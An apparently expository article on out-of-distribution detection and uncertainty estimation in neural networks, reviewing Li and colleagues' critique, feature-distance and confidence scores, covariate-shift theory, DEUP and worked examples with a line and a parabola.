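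Detectors can also lose accuracy when the features contain the right information. Suppose the ID features form a single Gaussian cloud, scaled to a variance of 1 in every direction, and the OOD inputs differ only by a shift of 3 units in one direction. Squared distance along that direction separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.97. If squared distance is instead measured over 768 directions, the number of features in a ViT-B/16, the AUROC drops to 0.56. The shift still adds 9 to the average, but the total has a standard deviation of about 39 among ID inputs. With 32 directions, the AUROC would be about 0.76.

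Something similar happens in real networks. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which points vary most, to the ID and OOD features together. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the Mahalanobis score the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average and closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle for the ViTs.

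An operator can't copy this procedure because it needs the OOD images to find the directions and to decide how many to keep. The chosen directions also don't transfer between OOD datasets. With ViT-S/16, the 32 directions that helped with the new classes in ImageNet-OOD made detection much worse on Textures and on iNaturalist plants. Some methods, including ViM and the relative Mahalanobis score, try to guess the useful directions from ID data alone. The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts the distance to a single cloud fitted to all the classes together. On the ViTs, neither method improved much on the plain Mahalanobis score, and they sometimes did worse.

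### Which label, or which source?

Confidence scores also mix up two kinds of doubt. *Label uncertainty* is doubt about which known label fits. *OOD uncertainty* is doubt about whether the input came from the training distribution. For example, a photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a lamp might fit two of a classifier's labels equally well. A probability of 0.5 for each label would then be sensible, even if the photograph is an ordinary ID input.

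ImageNet contains many such pictures. Li and colleagues selected images that human annotators had given several valid labels, and found that networks were much less confident on them than on other ImageNet images. Confidence scores separated these images from the new classes in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A more accurate classifier wouldn't necessarily separate them better, since low confidence is justified when an image has several valid labels.

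Networks can also be confident about inputs that belong to none of their classes. When the researchers trained LeNet-5, a small early image network, to tell cars from trucks, it labelled many clear pictures of dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as it gave real trucks. ImageNet classifiers did no better than guessing at separating ID images from the "striped" class in Textures. But many Textures images show ImageNet objects, so some of the striped images may show an ImageNet class such as a zebra, and accepting those as ID would be correct.

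MSP's FPR@95 averaged 66.5% over 14 networks and three OOD sets. The averages for energy, entropy and the largest logit were also above 60%. Accepting inputs at random would give an FPR@95 of 95%, so these confidence scores do help distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones, but on average they caught fewer than 40% of the unfamiliar images.

### Is it an error to accept a sentence pair that the model labels correctly?

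The worst figures came from a language test. The language model BART was trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to judge whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on that dataset. Li and colleagues then gave it pairs from SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, and from QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia.

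Four confidence scores accepted between 95.0% and 95.7% of the SNLI pairs, which is no better than ignoring the input. They accepted between 82.6% and 88.4% of the QNLI pairs. (The paper's text gives a figure above 92% for QNLI, which disagrees with its own table.)

SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so it's debatable whether accepting its pairs is a mistake. For example, the caption "A man plays a guitar on a stage" entails "A person is making music", whichever dataset the pair came from. If BART labels the pair as entailment, rejecting it prevents no error. An operator might still want to know that captions have started to arrive, but could learn that more easily from a batch of inputs than from one pair.

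Li and colleagues say that many applications should prefer a model that copes with mild covariate shift over a detector that flags it. The SNLI result shows their main point, that confidence doesn't reveal where a pair came from, but it doesn't show that BART is unsafe on captions. To judge BART by that standard, we would need its accuracy on the accepted pairs, which FPR@95 doesn't measure.

QNLI is better evidence of a harmful failure. Its task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. A question makes no claim for a sentence to contradict, so BART's three labels don't really fit.

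### Hybrid scores, outliers and an extra class

Combining features and confidence would help if they failed on different inputs. Li and colleagues added a normalised Mahalanobis score to a normalised MSP score. The sum beat both individual scores on Textures for some networks, but it had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, which also combines features with logits, was no more consistent. When a dog's features match a cat's, the logits match too, so adding the scores can't separate the two animals.

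*Outlier exposure* changes the training instead. Developers show the classifier a second set of images from outside its classes and train it to be unsure about them. With $K$ classes, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

The first term falls as the classifier gives a higher probability to the correct label $y$ of an ID image $x$. The second term is smallest when an outlier $x'$ gets the same probability for every class, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this term. For an outlier with logits of 4, 1 and 0, the expression in the second bracket is 2.40. Equal logits would reduce it to $\log 3 = 1.10$, so training pushes each outlier's logits closer together.

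*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) introduced the method and reported that what a network learns from one set of outliers carries over to others. However, *Out-of-distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation* (2023) points out that training outliers usually differ a great deal from the ones that arrive later, and that the network may remain overconfident about those later outliers.

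Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a set of other photographs as outliers. Detection improved on most test sets of new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like photographs. The classifier also became less accurate. Its accuracy fell by more than 10% on covariate shifts, which included the CIFAR-10 classes in pictures from other collections and the usual corruptions such as fog and low contrast. Training a network to give low confidence on a broad range of pictures may also lower its confidence on altered pictures of its own classes. Li and colleagues tested one small network with one set of outliers, so the loss of accuracy could be quite different elsewhere, but it is worth measuring when using the method.

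Another option is to add a class for "anything else", so that the classifier has a correct label for an aeroplane. This addresses the objection directly, but it requires examples of anything else. The researchers trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class. It failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. Li and colleagues conclude that the extra class works when the OOD inputs in training resemble those in use. They doubt that this is realistic for self-driving cars, where the surprises differ each time. (They extend the criticism to ensembles and other estimates of epistemic uncertainty.)

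### How far does scale help?

Larger networks trained on more varied images learn more of the features that a detector needs. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP's FPR@95 was 83.2% with ResNet-18 and 56.2% with the largest version of DINOv2, a ViT trained without labels. The energy score's FPR@95 fell from 84.5% to 46.9%.

The oracle's error was still above 5% for the largest DINOv2, which Li and colleagues treat as a sign that scale doesn't remove the problem. But an error slightly above 5% would allow an AUROC of nearly 0.95, which many operators would be glad to have. Most of the remaining loss is the gap between the oracle and the best ordinary score, and using OOD data to choose the right directions closes much of that gap.

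The strongest objection to the dog-and-cat experiment is that few developers now train a network on three classes from scratch. A network pretrained on a broad collection of images probably already separates dogs from cats, even if its current task doesn't require it. Li and colleagues accept that extensive pretraining generally improves detection. The title of the conference version, *Position* (2025), limits the claim to supervised classifiers.

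Newer results support the reply. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) uses DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, without further training. It fits one mean and one covariance matrix to the features of unlabelled ID images and scores new images by Mahalanobis distance. The table gives AUROCs for three sizes of DINOv3. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

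| ID images | OOD images | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (100 other classes) | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
| ImageNet-200 | NINCO | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |

Density models of pixels gave images of house numbers a higher density than the training images. A single Gaussian in the right coordinates separates them almost perfectly, so the choice of coordinates mattered more than the sophistication of the density model. Scale helps most when the unfamiliar classes resemble the training classes, while detection of the less similar house numbers gets very slightly worse. The SSB-hard figures are hard to interpret because many of its images show ImageNet objects, a problem NINCO doesn't have.

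Barkley and colleagues also tried a more elaborate detector that trains a small diffusion model on the features and measures the slope and curvature of their log-density around each input. On the two ImageNet-200 tests, the average gap between the detectors shrank from 0.093 with the small network to 0.005 with the large one. Results for language models are more mixed. With Qwen3 models, Mahalanobis distance detected user requests of an unknown kind with an AUROC of 0.856 at 0.6 billion parameters and 0.903 at 4 billion. But in a test that used text from other sources as OOD data, the largest Qwen3 model reached only 0.951, while the much older BERT reached 0.965.

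These detectors compare each new input with a sample of ID data that the operator supplies, so "unfamiliar" means unlike that sample. The network may still have seen many similar images in pretraining. Operators often want to detect inputs unlike their sample, but this difference is only weak evidence of whether the network can handle the input.

Training on the task's own labels can undo some of the benefit. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that DINOv2, without fine-tuning, detected OOD images better than several other large vision models. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, its results got worse on three of four OOD sets. This fits Li and colleagues' explanation for the dogs and cats, since training on a fixed list of labels does nothing to preserve features that aren't needed to predict those labels.

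### Repairs that need no unfamiliar data

Some failures of the distance scores come from the lengths of the feature vectors rather than from missing information. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) examined why the Mahalanobis score works well on some ImageNet networks and badly on others of similar accuracy. The score assumes that each class's feature vectors form a Gaussian cloud, which in a space with a thousand or so dimensions would give them nearly equal lengths. In the networks where the score did badly, the lengths varied far more than this, both within classes and between them. Short vectors were scored as familiar whether they were ID or OOD, so pictures of a single colour, which produce weak activations, could pass as familiar.

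The repair is to divide each feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distance:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x) \rVert}$$

For the SwinV2-B network, this cut FPR@95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. Averaged over 44 networks and five OOD sets, FPR@95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, compared with 52.7% for MSP. The best network reached 17.7%. Three networks got slightly worse, two of which already had well-behaved feature lengths. Feature distances therefore failed partly because of a poor fit to the ID data, which an operator can find and correct using ID data alone.

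The best results also depend heavily on pretraining. The large ConvNeXtV2 network had an FPR@95 of 18.8% with pretraining on ImageNet-21K and 36.2% without it. On NINCO the figures were 18.4% and 43.0%. As with ImageNet-OOD, some of the "unfamiliar" objects may have appeared in the pretraining data.

A repair can fail when the architecture changes. Guglielmo and Masana tested a version of ASH whose rescaling factor depends on the sum of all the activations divided by the sum of the largest ones. With ImageNet as the ID data, its AUROC was 0.90 on ResNet-50 and 0.27 on a ConvNeXt network. The ratio is at least 1 on ResNet-50, whose activations are never negative, but it can fall below 1 or even below zero on ConvNeXt, whose activations can be negative. Guglielmo and Masana's own method, ranked activation shift, had AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.85 on the same two networks. An operator who picked a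 detector from a ResNet-50 leaderboard could therefore get one that does worse than chance on a different network.

Benchmarks can also make a good detector look bad. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) investigated a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, where memos were the OOD class. The classifier had trained on memos, and the detector's ID sample included them, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After the classifier was retrained without memos, the AUROC was 0.911. A supervised linear classifier, similar to the oracle, separated the memos almost perfectly both before and after retraining.

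Balachandran says this complements Li and colleagues' argument, since removing the memos from training fixes the error. But the gap between the oracle and real detectors remained after the correction. In a test on newsgroup posts, a supervised classifier separated Mac hardware from the other topics with an AUROC of 0.88, while detectors without OOD data scored between 0.51 and 0.60.

### What happens if you nudge the input?

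The detector in the memo study switches off random groups of the network's components and records how an input's features change. After the correction, it did no better than plain Mahalanobis distance on the features of the intact network. A post on the forum LessWrong, *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution given only model weights*, proposes disturbing the input instead of the network. This method needs no training data, labels or list of classes.

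The method runs an input $x$ through the network and records the activations $a$ at some middle layer. It then changes the input slightly, runs it again to get $a'$, and computes the cosine similarity

$$\cos(a, a') = \frac{a \cdot a'}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert a' \rVert}$$

which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction. A large drop below 1 counts as familiar and a small drop as unfamiliar. The author's explanation is that a network discards information that its task doesn't need. Training gives the familiar kinds of input more room in the space of activations, so a small change there moves the activations a long way. Unfamiliar regions are "pinched", and a nudge changes little.

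One commenter objected that the post gave results for only four images, some of them photographs with scribbles drawn on them, and that the difference between two of the scores didn't look large. The author replied that anyone could try the code on their own pictures, and that another user had reproduced the effect in language models. This reply is a reason to test the method properly, but it doesn't include a measured error rate.

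The same commenter asked why a network's activations shouldn't change quickly in some regions and slowly in others within a single distribution. The pinching argument doesn't rule this out. A classifier's activations might change quickly near the boundary between two classes and slowly in the middle of one, and both places can contain plenty of ID data. Training with augmentation also works against the proposed rule, because it teaches a network to give similar outputs for slightly altered versions of familiar pictures.

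Contrast causes a more specific difficulty. In the simplified network without added constants, multiplying the input by $c$ multiplies the activations by $c$, so for a nudge $\varepsilon$

$$f(cx + \varepsilon) = c\, f\!\left(x + \frac{\varepsilon}{c}\right)$$

Cosine similarity ignores the factor $c$. Nudging a picture after reducing its contrast to a tenth therefore has the same effect as nudging the original ten times as hard. The activations would usually change direction more, and the rule would rate a dog in thick fog as *more* familiar than the same dog on a clear day. Scaling the nudge to the picture's contrast would remove this effect, but the foggy and clear pictures would then get identical scores.

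When other commenters pointed to existing papers, the author answered that those papers either need a dataset or rely on a classifier's confidence. That's a fair distinction, but *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning* had also looked for a detector that uses the network without any sample of data.

One commenter thought the most similar method was the one in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Lee and AlRegib, 2020). It measures how much the network's weights would have to change to fit an input, on the reasoning that an unfamiliar input requires a larger change. The forum author objected that this needs the input's label, a loss function and an extra backward pass through the network. It doesn't need the input's label, because Lee and AlRegib use an artificial label that marks every class as correct. But unlike the nudge, it does need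 examples of the OOD data. For each pair of datasets, they trained a small network on gradients from both the familiar and the unfamiliar images. Its AUROC of 0.998 for telling CIFAR-10 from house numbers is therefore closer to an oracle's result than to that of a detector not trained on house numbers.

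## How can a poor model be told apart from an unfamiliar input?

A high score from any of these detectors, whether based on confidence, distance or gradients, doesn't show whether the model would have failed on the input or whether a better model would have succeeded. Even a two-parameter model can illustrate the difference between a poor model and an unfamiliar input.

Suppose the true relation is $y = x^2$ and the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The straight line with the smallest average squared error is

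$$\hat y = x - \tfrac{1}{6}$$

The slope is the covariance of $x$ and $x^2$ divided by the variance of $x$. Both are 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line is never off by more than 1/6 within the training range, so a developer who can tolerate errors of 0.2 would accept it.

At $x = 2$ the line predicts 1.83, but the true value is 4. This error is 13 times the line's largest error in the training range. A parabola fitted to the same points recovers $x^2$ and predicts 4 exactly. The input lies about five standard deviations from the mean of the training inputs. A detector that uses only the inputs gives it the same score for both models, even though only the line fails there.

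The line can fail on familiar inputs too. If the developer can tolerate errors of at most 0.1, the line is too inaccurate for inputs below 0.07 or above 0.93, which make up about 14% of the training range. A detector of unfamiliar data shouldn't flag those inputs, because they are within the range the model was trained on. Collecting more data between 0 and 1 won't help, because $x - 1/6$ is already the best line.

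This example favours the parabola because it assumes that $y = x^2$ holds everywhere. Suppose instead that the true relation follows $x^2$ up to 1 and then continues as the straight line $2x - 1$. The training data would be the same, but the true value at 2 would be 3, and the parabola would be wrong by 1. No measurement between 0 and 1 can distinguish the two cases.

### When does a change of inputs do lasting harm?

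A *misspecified* model is one whose family contains no member that matches the true relation. The line is misspecified here and the parabola isn't. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, worked out what this means for a model that will meet a different mix of inputs from the one it trained on. The usual way to fit a model is *maximum likelihood*, which picks the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. (With Gaussian noise in the labels, this is the same as minimising squared error.) If the model is correctly specified, plain maximum likelihood is the best choice in large samples. If it is misspecified, the best choice is to weight each training example by the density ratio

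$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

Suppose instead that 90% of the training inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1 and 10% between 1 and 2, but the model will run only on inputs between 1 and 2. Training inputs between 0 and 1 then get a weight of 0, and those between 1 and 2 get a weight of 10.

| Model | Weights | Fitted curve | Prediction at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | none | 1.62x − 0.44 | 2.79 |
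| Line | density ratio | 3x − 2.17 | 3.83 |
| Parabola | either | x² | 4 |

Weighting brings the line within 1/6 of the truth over the whole upper interval but makes it useless near 0, where the line predicts −2.17. The parabola doesn't need the weights. If the labels were noisy, the weights would make its fit worse, because they would discard about 900 out of 1,000 examples that still carry information about the coefficients.

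Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended the result from very large samples to finite ones and from weighted fits to all possible algorithms. They proved that, for a correctly specified model, no method does better than plain maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. The extra loss on the new inputs shrinks in proportion to

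$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\left(\mathcal{I}_T\, \mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\right)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, and $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ are the *Fisher information* under the training inputs and the new inputs. Fisher information measures how precisely a set of inputs pins down the parameters. For a parabola trained on inputs between 0 and 1, the trace is 3 if the new inputs have the same distribution and 873 if they all sit at $x = 2$. The shift therefore multiplies the amount of data needed by about 290. That may be ruinous in practice, but the error still goes to zero as data accumulates. The error of the original line at $x = 2$ stays at 2.17 however much data the developer collects between 0 and 1.

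In *Lecture 3*, a set of teaching slides on covariate shift, Feng and Tian (2024) give two conditions for this good behaviour: the model must be correctly specified, and the training inputs must determine its parameters. If every training input were either 0 or 1, then $y = x$ and $y = x^2$ would fit equally well, however many examples there were. The weighted fit works only if the training data cover the places where new inputs fall. In the original example, the training density at $x = 2$ is zero, so the ratio is infinite and there is no training example to weight. Feng and Tian say this case can't be fixed in general.

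Researchers disagree about how much of this applies to neural networks. Ge and colleagues argue that correct specification is becoming more realistic, because a large enough network can represent almost any relation. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) argue the opposite in *DEUP*, because in practice regularisation, early stopping and a limited computing budget keep a network from reaching much of what it could represent, especially when data is scarce. Large networks also have trouble meeting the second condition. A family flexible enough to contain $x^2$ also contains the curve that turns straight at 1, so greater flexibility helps with specification but makes it harder for the data to single out one answer. The main theorem of Ge and colleagues also assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, while the loss of a deep network usually has many.

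### Noise, the wrong family and too little data

Lahlou and colleagues divide a model's expected error at an input into three parts. One is noise in the label, which no model could predict. Another is the gap between the truth and the best model in the chosen family. The last is the gap between that best model and the one that training actually produced, which comes from limited data and limited computation. For squared error, averaged over possible training sets, the division is approximately

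$$\underbrace{\sigma^2(x)}_{\text{label noise}} + \underbrace{\big(h^*(x) - \mu(x)\big)^2}_{\text{shortfall of the family}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - h^*(x))^2\big]}_{\text{shortage of data}}$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the average correct label at $x$, $\sigma^2(x)$ is the variance of the label at $x$, $h^*$ is the best member of the family for the training distribution, and $f$ is the fitted model. The table applies this to the line and the parabola, with 1,000 training inputs between 0 and 1 and label noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

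| Input | Model | Label noise | Shortfall of the family | Shortage of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | line | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.0001 |
| x = 0 | parabola | 0.010 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| x = 2 | line | 0.010 | 4.69 | 0.0005 |
| x = 2 | parabola | 0.010 | 0 | 0.0087 |

More data of the same kind reduces only the values in the last column, and a better model family reduces those in the column before it. At $x = 2$, more data would help the parabola, while the line needs replacing. Someone who has only the model's prediction and the correct label sees a single error and can't separate it into its three parts.

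The same division works for classifiers. Suppose a picture is so blurry that 70% of competent annotators would call it a dog and 30% a cat. The best possible prediction, 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for cat, has an average log loss of 0.61. A classifier that predicts 0.95 and 0.05 has an average loss of 0.93. The blur accounts for 0.61 of that loss, and the remaining 0.32 is the *excess risk*, the part that a better model or more data could remove.

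### What disagreement between models can measure

Uncertainty that more data would not remove is *aleatoric*, and uncertainty about which model is right is *epistemic*. Researchers usually estimate them with an *ensemble*, a set of networks trained separately on the same data from different random starting points. In a Bayesian treatment, the networks stand in for samples from the *posterior*, the probability distribution over parameters $\Theta$ given the training data. Li and colleagues write the division as

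$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}[p(y \mid x, \Theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H(p(y \mid x, \Theta))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(Y; \Theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. The total is the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction. The aleatoric term is the average of the members' own entropies. The remainder, the mutual information $I(Y;\Theta)$, is zero when all members give the same probabilities and grows as they disagree.

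| Picture | Members' probabilities for "dog" | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too blurry to tell | all 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Members disagree | half 0.99, half 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Aeroplane that every member calls a dog | all 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

The average prediction is 0.5 for both of the top two pictures, so a confidence score can't separate them, but the ensemble can. This is an advantage over a single classifier, which mixes up uncertainty about the label with other kinds of uncertainty. The ensemble doesn't help with the aeroplane, because every member makes the same mistake.

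Disagreement between models can far understate their error, as the line shows. If 100 developers each drew their own 1,000 noisy examples between 0 and 1 and fitted a line, their predictions at $x = 2$ would have a standard deviation of about 0.02. Parabolas would vary more, with a standard deviation of about 0.09, because they have an extra coefficient to estimate. But the line's typical error at $x = 2$ is 2.17, about a hundred times the standard deviation of its predictions, while the parabola's is 0.09. Judging the models by disagreement would therefore wrongly favor the line.

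Lahlou and colleagues show the same fault in a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that fits a whole distribution over curves. They fitted one to points between 0 and 0.5 and between 1.5 and 2. In the gap, the true curve ran well outside the model's uncertainty band. When they added five more points, the band shrank to almost nothing everywhere, even though the earlier model had been badly wrong about the gap. They also cite a theorem that explains why widening the band by a fixed amount wouldn't solve the problem. If the model family is wrong, Bayesian intervals can be too narrow or too wide, and they aren't guaranteed to cover the truth at the stated rate.

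Some papers use "epistemic uncertainty" to mean how atypical an input is. *Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) factors the density of an example into $p(y \mid x)$ and $p(x)$, and attaches aleatoric uncertainty to the first factor and epistemic uncertainty to the second. For a classifier of cows and camels, a blurry cow has high aleatoric uncertainty and a screwdriver has high epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty in this sense would be the same at $x = 2$ for the line and the parabola, because both factors describe the data. A clear, ordinary picture of a cow that the classifier calls a camel has low uncertainty of both kinds, so a system built on these two quantities alone cannot show that the model is poor. Papers that report "epistemic uncertainty" may therefore be measuring disagreement, excess risk or atypicality. At $x = 2$, the line scores low on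 disagreement and high on the other two.

### Does more familiar data wear the signal out?

Li and colleagues object to using epistemic uncertainty as an OOD score for a different reason. With unlimited ID data, the posterior would concentrate on one set of parameters, and epistemic uncertainty would fall to zero for every input. Unfamiliar inputs would still exist, so epistemic uncertainty can't be the same thing as unfamiliarity.

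They illustrated this with a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They kept its features fixed, placed a posterior over the weights of a new last layer, and trained that layer to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the posterior contracted and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of an ordinary classifier with a single set of weights.

One reply is that real networks are far from the limit. The layer in this experiment had only about 1,500 weights, few enough for a modest dataset to determine. A whole ResNet-18 has roughly 11 million, and many different settings of them fit the training data about equally well, so separately trained copies can keep giving different predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The decline also stopped at the level of an ordinary classifier, so the extra data removed the benefit of the Bayesian treatment but did no further harm.

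The parabola suggests another reply. With noise variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of its prediction is about $873\,\sigma^2/n$ at $x = 2$ and averages about $3\,\sigma^2/n$ over familiar inputs. Both shrink as $n$ grows, but their ratio stays at 291. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so disagreement alone would rank $x = 2$ as stranger than familiar inputs at any $n$. The signal fades only when one adds the label noise, which doesn't shrink. With 1,000 examples the total variances are 0.0187 and 0.0100, but with 100,000 they are 0.01009 and 0.01000. Li and colleagues plotted the MSP of the averaged prediction, which also combines the two kinds of uncertainty. The epistemic term alone might have worked better, although an ensemble of five networks can't measure very small differences reliably.

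Whether the contraction is a fault depends on whether the operator wants to detect unfamiliar inputs or likely errors. A parabola fitted to 100,000 points deserves confidence at $x = 2$, even if that input is unfamiliar, provided the relation continues as $x^2$. A line fitted to 100,000 points doesn't deserve that confidence, but the disagreement among fitted lines shrinks in the same way. Li and colleagues therefore have a good case against using epistemic uncertainty to detect unfamiliar data. When it is used to warn of errors, its main weakness is that the model may be misspecified.

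### Training a second model to predict the error

Lahlou and colleagues propose estimating the excess risk directly, which would include the shortfall of the family. Their method, direct epistemic uncertainty prediction (DEUP), starts with labelled examples that the main model did not train on. For each of these, one computes the main model's loss. A second model, the *error predictor*, then learns to predict that loss from the input. Subtracting an estimate of the label noise leaves an estimate of the excess risk:

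$$u(x) = e(x) - a(x)$$

The held-out examples matter because a model's errors on its training data understate its errors on new data. The noise term $a(x)$ is zero if the labels are exact. If the same input can be measured several times, as in repeated biological assays, the variance of the results estimates $a(x)$. If neither applies, one can leave $a(x)$ out and treat $e(x)$ as an upper bound, but then one again can't tell a blurry picture from a poor model.

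On familiar inputs, this would show that the line fits poorly. Its errors are largest near 0 and 1, and an error predictor would learn that from a few hundred examples. At $x = 2$, however, the error predictor has to extrapolate too. A quadratic fitted to the line's squared errors between 0 and 1 predicts a squared error of 0.11 at $x = 2$, but the true figure is 4.69. A fourth-degree polynomial would predict it exactly, because the squared error is itself a fourth-degree polynomial. The investigator can't know that from the held-out data, so the problem of choosing the right form of model has moved from the main model to the error predictor.

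DEUP has ways to reduce the problem. If someone has labelled a few unfamiliar inputs, the held-out data can include them. The error predictor can also take the input's estimated density and an ensemble's disagreement as extra features, and so learn, for example, that errors grow where density is low. DEUP suits systems that choose new examples, have them labelled and retrain, because each new label tests the old model before the system trains on it. In such settings, Lahlou and colleagues found that the raw input alone was not enough and that the extra features were critical.

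Even a perfect error predictor gives an average over the conditions in its data. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) makes this point about models that rank company shares, where the training data mixes several market regimes. Suppose that for a certain kind of share the model's expected error is 0.1 in calm markets and 0.5 in a crisis, and that crises make up 10% of the data. If the inputs look the same in both regimes, the predicted error is 0.14 in both.

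### What can an investigator test?

An investigator who can obtain labels and retrain models can learn much more than from any score computed on a single input. For the clear photograph of a dog that the cat-and-dog classifier labelled a cat, the easiest check is to test the classifier on *held-out familiar pictures close to it*. If the classifier gets 40 of the 200 nearest ones wrong, its error rate in that neighbourhood is about 20%, give or take 6 percentage points, and the model is poor there whether or not the new picture is unusual. If it gets only two wrong, the investigator learns less, because the mistake on the dog may be bad luck, or the neighbours may resemble the picture in ways that don't matter. If the investigator measures closeness with the network's own features, an unfamiliar dog's nearest neighbours can all be correctly classified cats. The check also fails for inputs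 beyond the edge of the data. For example, the nearest familiar inputs to $x = 2$ lie just below 1, where the line is off by at most 1/6.

*Training a stronger model on the same data* tests whether the model family is at fault. If the parabola gets $x = 2$ right after seeing only inputs between 0 and 1, the data contained enough information and the fault lies with the line. This test requires the correct answer at $x = 2$, because a disagreement between two models doesn't show which one is wrong. Both models must also have the same training data. DINOv2 beats ResNet-50 on the ImageNet-ES photographs, for example, but it had both a better family and more data, so the comparison can't show which explains its lead. If the stronger model fails too, the cause remains unclear, because the data may be too thin or both models may have the same flaw.

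An experiment that takes more work is to *add labelled data like the inputs the model gets wrong and retrain*. When a tenth of the training inputs came from between 1 and 2, the line's prediction at $x = 2$ rose from 1.83 to 2.79. It was still wrong by 1.2, and the line's error at 0 had grown from 0.17 to 0.44. When new data improves predictions in one place but leaves a large error there and increases the error elsewhere, the model family is typically too small. If the new data had corrected the prediction at $x = 2$ without increasing the error elsewhere, a shortage of data would be the better explanation. The result is harder to interpret with neural networks because, as Lahlou and colleagues point out, the set of functions a network can effectively reach depends on its training data, so new examples may enlarge the family as well as supply missing information. Errors that remain after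 trying both a stronger model and more data may come from the labels, which the investigator can check by asking several annotators to label the same pictures.

To test whether the inputs have changed, which none of these experiments does, an investigator can *train a classifier to separate old inputs from new ones*. This requires a batch of new inputs but no labels for them. If the classifier's AUROC on held-out inputs stays near 0.5, the test has detected no difference. If the old and new batches are the same size and the classifier is well calibrated, its output also gives the density ratio. An output of 0.8 for "new" means that such an input is four times as common in the new batch as in the old one, and that ratio can serve as Shimodaira's weight. The new batch thus provides a sample from the other source, which is part of what was missing when Bayes' rule was applied to a single picture.

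A high AUROC here doesn't imply that the model makes more errors. The classifier might separate the batches perfectly because someone changed the image compression. It would also perfectly separate inputs around $x = 2$ from the parabola's training inputs, even though the parabola predicts well there. If the correct labels have changed but the inputs have not, the AUROC stays at 0.5 while the model's error rate rises.

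The same question arises when a language model gets a fact wrong. Suppose a model gives the wrong birth year for both an obscure poet and a famous one. If the training text mentions the obscure poet's birth only once, the likely cause is a shortage of data. That is an unlikely cause for the famous poet, whose birth year may appear thousands of times. Most outsiders can't count the mentions because they lack access to the training text, but they can reword the question. If the model consistently answers some wordings correctly, it has stored the fact but fails to retrieve it for others. Asking the same question many times is less informative because every answer comes from the same weights. A mistake learned from a popular misconception would recur each time, just as every straight line in an ensemble misses the same curve.

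### How much of a drop in accuracy comes from the inputs?

Investigators often start from a drop in accuracy over a whole batch. The drop may come from a change in the mix of inputs $p(x)$, in the relation $p(y \mid x)$ between inputs and labels, or in both. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky have developed a method for dividing the drop between these two causes. Invented figures for a classifier used by day and at dusk illustrate the split.

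| Pictures | Old share | Old error rate | New share | New error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 80% | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| Dusk | 20% | 20% | 60% | 30% |
| All | 100% | 8% | 100% | 20% |

The error rate has risen by 12 points. Applying the old error rates to the new shares gives 14%, so the change in mix accounts for 6 points and the higher error at dusk for the other 6. But applying the new error rates to the old shares gives 10%, so the higher error at dusk accounts for only 2 points and the mix for 10. Both calculations are correct, but the first compares the error rates at the new mix and the second at the old mix.

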